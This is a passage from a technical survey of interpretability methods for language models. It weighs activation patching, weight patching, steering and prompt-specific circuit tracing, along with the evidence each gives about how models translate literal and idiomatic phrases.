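| Average layer where the first route ends | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Facts with a different second route | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average layer where the second route ends | 13.9 | 18.1 |

The search was greedy, so it may have missed some routes. But Hochman and colleagues don't know whether the model uses the second route in an ordinary run, and suggest it could be a remnant of training.

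The results also show that a patch can easily miss information that is present. In Llama, overwriting the finished vector at the name destroyed the answer in 99.5% of cases. But inserting that same vector into the later layers, while leaving the Gates activations in the earlier ones, failed to produce the answer "German" in 44.5% of cases, apparently because later positions also read versions of the vector from earlier layers.

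Some null results are still useful. A researcher can compare what later components contribute before and after an ablation, as McGrath and colleagues did. If a later head contributes more afterwards, the next step is to ablate that head and the original component together. This comparison can miss two heads that always carry the same signal, as in the function $a + b - ab$.

### Producing a signal or passing it on

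When a patch changes the translation, the patched component may only be relaying what an earlier component computed. Activation patching can't easily distinguish relaying a result from computing it.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, move the intervention from activations to weights. They use two versions of one model, a base model and a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. Both receive the same prompt, and the researchers copy the weights of one head or neuron from the tuned model into the base model. If $F$ measures how strongly the model's internal state represents the instruction, the score is

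$$\frac{F(\text{base with the transplant}) - F(\text{base})}{F(\text{tuned}) - F(\text{base})}$$

This is the same recovered share as in activation patching. $F$ measures how closely the model's current state points in the direction of the average difference between the residual stream with and without the instruction.

In an invented example of what the change achieves, a neuron multiplies an input of 1 by a weight $w$, and a head copies the result to the last position. Fine-tuning has raised $w$ from 0 to 1 and left the head unchanged.

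| Copied from the tuned model into the base model | Signal at the last position |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| The neuron's activation | 1 |
| The head's activation | 1 |
| The neuron's weight | 1 |
| The head's weights | 0 |

Activation patching gives both components full marks. Weight patching gives them only to the neuron, because the transplanted head has nothing to copy.

Activation patching and weight patching also disagreed in real models. For one instruction, to write the whole answer in capital letters, activation patching in Llama 3.2 3B pointed mainly to attention heads in the middle layers, and weight patching to neurons in early layers. Removing a few of the heads sharply reduced performance, but transplanting them into the base model restored little of it. Removing the early neurons did more damage, and transplanting them restored much more of the behaviour. Sun and colleagues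 also traced which neurons supply the top 20 heads. The overlap between these neurons and those from weight patching was 0.78 for the best-matching head and averaged 0.51 over all 20. The researchers conclude that early neurons are the likely source of the signal and that the heads collect and route it.

The comparison may somewhat understate the heads' importance. The researchers transplanted only each head's query and output weights, because several heads can share the same key and value weights. If fine-tuning changed what a head copies by altering its value weights, the test would miss that change. It would also miss any component that does the same thing in both versions of the model, just as activation patching misses a component that behaves identically on both prompts.

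The searches for translation heads relied on activations or attention patterns, so a head found this way could be a source or a relay. A researcher could apply weight patching to idioms by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning that teaches it to translate them. That would locate what the fine-tuning added, but not the general knowledge of German or French the model already had.

A head that relays information can still be important. If a head copies from "cloud" only when the prompt is a translation request, the translation depends on that selection, but the meaning of "cloud" does not originate in the head.

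### Activations the model would not produce itself

Patching can show how a model normally works only if the patched state resembles one the model could reach without intervention, and often it does not. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric reason. Suppose the natural activations for some concept fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, at distance $\sqrt{2}$ from its centre. They also found that three common kinds of intervention moved activations in real models away from their natural distribution.

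Such a shift is harmless if later layers ignore it. It is misleading if it produces the expected answer through a normally dormant pathway, as patching only part of an activation can do. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a tiny network that returns its input $x$. Its three hidden units hold $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is

$$y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3$$

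The output is $2h_2 + h_3$, and $h_2$ is always 0 without patching, so only $h_3$ carries the signal to the output. Suppose we patch from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. Replacing $h_3$ gives $(1, 0, 5)$ and an output of 5. Patching along the diagonal of $h_1$ and $h_2$ instead gives $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is also $2\cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, even though $h_3$, the unit that normally carries the signal, hasn't changed. The second patch works because it moves part of the difference in $h_1$ between the runs into $h_2$, where it affects the output.

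They then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, on the task of completing "John gave a drink to" with the other person's name. They used gradient descent to find two directions that encode which of the two names came first, one in an MLP that earlier work had found unimportant and one in the residual stream. In the table, 100% in the middle column means the patch made the two names equally likely on average.

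| Patch | Logit difference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part later layers ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part the name-copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing one direction within the MLP activation removed almost half of the logit difference, although replacing the whole activation had no useful effect. Most of the one-direction effect depended on a part of the direction that can't normally influence the output. The effect of replacing the direction in the residual stream did not depend mainly on such a part.

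Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the check also rejects genuine directions. In the tiny network, $h_3$ carries the signal, and its direction is $(0, 0, 1)$. Removing the part that the output ignores leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with this vector raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, so the check would count the direction of $h_3$ as an illusion.

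The objection holds only if the new vector keeps its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define a patch with a vector of length 1, and Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to strengthen their point. Instead, rescaling gives $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$ and restores the full output of 5. Rescaling also restores the full output for the misleading diagonal, because the output depends on only one direction of the hidden vector. Both directions fail the check without rescaling and pass it with rescaling, so the tiny network can't show whether the check is sound.

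The two groups also disagree about GPT-2. Wu and colleagues think that a patch that changes 4.2% of answers has failed to locate anything. They point out that a probability moving from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as removing about half of the logit difference. That is true of a near-tie, but the average logit difference in these prompts was about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1. Removing 46.7% of it lowers the odds to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that several components usually contribute to one signal, so a component can matter even if patching it alone doesn't change the answer.

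*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, September 2026) reports a larger experiment that helps to show when the problem is serious. Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, so the researchers could tell exactly which patches relied on them. In a task with "he" and "she", they used gradient descent to search for a direction that changed the pronoun. When the hidden pathway pushed single neurons outside their usual range, 81% to 100% of the successful patches used it, so it was evidently easier to exploit than the model's own mechanism.

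In the unmodified models, by contrast, no successful patch of a whole activation showed dependence on abnormal activity, and at most 0.8% of successes with the other standard methods did. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B when Liu and Chen forced the search away from the direction that normally carries the signal. In one task, about 30% of those successes seemed to depend on abnormal activity.

This is fairly reassuring for translation experiments, most of which replace whole activations. But the test caught at most 2.6% of planted pathways in which each neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual. It also didn't cover pathways that run through attention. Checking that the patched vector looks natural is no substitute, because in the pronoun task, patches that succeeded through the wrong pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than patches that succeeded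 through the right one.

### Steering and location

Adding a vector to the residual stream can make a model answer in French or use more figurative language, but the layer where the vector works best isn't necessarily where the model normally determines the language or style. All layers share the residual stream, so if a head in layer 20 reads a certain direction, adding a vector in that direction at any earlier layer can affect that head, as long as nothing in between removes the vector. Steering is therefore evidence that something later reads the direction. It doesn't identify the component that normally writes to that direction, or show that any component does.

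In 2023, Hase and colleagues asked in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* whether the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it. According to Hochman and colleagues, the most effective places to edit often differed from those that localisation methods had identified, and edits could succeed even in layers where the fact supposedly wasn't stored.

Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation for the effect of a common type of edit, which adds a rank-one matrix $ab^{\mathsf T}$ to an MLP's output weights. For an MLP activation $x$, the edit adds $(b\cdot x)\,a$ to the residual stream. Suppose $b$ matches the activations for "Eiffel Tower" and later layers turn $a$ into "Rome". The edited model will then place the tower in Rome, whether or not that MLP had helped the model associate the tower with Paris. In GPT-2 XL, they approximated such edits by intervening on a single direction.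 The effect almost vanished when they removed the part of the direction that can't normally reach the output, which suggests that the edits can activate a dormant pathway.

Hochman and colleagues explain the mismatch differently. If retrieving a fact takes several necessary steps, an edit can succeed by changing any of them, including steps that only prepare the vector for a later layer. The edited layer would then have a normal role in retrieving the fact without storing it. Each explanation may be right for different layers.

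Strong steering also puts a model into unnatural states. Grant and colleagues note that some experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as 15. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that steering needs such large values partly because the next layer cancels some of what the researcher adds.

Evidence for where a computation happens has to include the model's ordinary behaviour. In GPT-2, for example, a direction in the residual stream separated sentences by the order of the names without any intervention. The heads thought to supply this information wrote to that direction, and it was close to the direction to which the name-copying heads were most sensitive (cosine similarity 0.78).

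The steering experiments by Lasnier and colleagues and by Laiyk and colleagues meet part of this standard, because their vectors come from particular heads and both groups also ran removal experiments. A vector computed from the whole residual stream would be weaker evidence, because it doesn't identify the components it came from.

### The same heads with different signals

Most circuits describe an average over many prompts, which can hide differences between them. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt, starting from the heads that contribute to the answer. To explain why a head attends where it does, the method splits the output of every earlier component into directions that the head can read, called signals, and ranks these by integrated gradients. It then removes the highest-ranked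 signals until the head's attention falls below a threshold. The removed signals become the circuit's connections, and the method repeats the process for the heads that produced them.

In the two-name task, GPT-2 small used clearly different circuits depending on whether the right name came first or second, but changes in wording hardly mattered. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, wording mattered more than order.

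The GPT-2 circuits shared many components. The same head in layer 9 copied the right name to the output whether that name came first or second, but the signals that directed its attention in the two cases had a negative cosine similarity. For "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads marked "Kelly" with a signal that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". When the right name came first, the head relied on more general cues about repeated structure. Ablating the head would impair performance on both kinds of prompt without showing that the model chooses the name differently in each.

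Franco and colleagues found a similar pattern across English, Spanish, French and Portuguese versions of the task in the multilingual model mGPT. The model reused components across the languages, but some signals were specific to one language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, with a correlation of 0.83 for syntactic distance, though four languages give only six pairs to compare.

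Literal and idiomatic translation might differ in the same way. Gomes found a head that connects the words of several idioms and matches different words in each, so a model could use the same heads for both readings but send them different signals. Whether that counts as one circuit or two depends on whether a circuit is defined by its components alone or also by the signals they receive.

Such differences may mean less than they appear to. The method selects signals greedily, so two prompts could yield different lists even if the model processes them in nearly the same way. A language model writes the descriptions of the signals, and only 31% of the signals in Gemma 2 2B passed a statistical test of whether their description fitted. The method also doesn't trace what caused an MLP to write a signal, which is a serious gap for idioms if much of the conversion from words to figurative meaning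 happens in MLPs.

### A ladder of claims

Researchers make claims ranging from modest to very strong based on these experiments. Each claim in the table needs more evidence than the ones above it.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This activation carries information that affects the output | A patch between matched prompts moves the score towards the expected answer, and patches from unrelated prompts do not |
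| The model uses this information in ordinary runs | Removing it from an ordinary run harms the translation, and the effect does not depend on unnatural activations |
| This component produces the information | Changing the component's weights creates or removes the information while its inputs stay the same |
| These components form a circuit for translating the test phrases | The model still translates them when the researcher replaces everything outside the circuit, and fails when the circuit or its connections are missing |
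| The circuit serves the task in general | The result holds for new phrases, prompt layouts and languages, and traces of single prompts show similar signals |
| Literal and idiomatic translation use separate circuits | Removing either circuit spoils one kind of translation and leaves the other intact |
| This is the literal translation circuit | Removing it prevents word-for-word translation but not the understanding of the same words in other tasks |

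An experiment can meet the condition in the table without showing that the two readings use separate circuits. Suppose a model works out both readings of "He kicked the bucket" with the same components until the end, where one head raises the logit of "starb" ("died") and another raises the logit of "trat" ("kicked"). Removing the first head makes the German translation literal, and removing the second makes it idiomatic. These results would meet the condition, but only the last step would be separate. To claim more, the researcher has to trace both heads' inputs backwards and report where the two computations begin to share components.

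The final claim needs a test outside translation. A literal translation circuit should be necessary for turning "bucket" into "Eimer". If removing the circuit also stops the model from answering an English question about what a bucket is for, then the circuit's components process the meaning of the word in general, and every other task that involves buckets would depend on them too.
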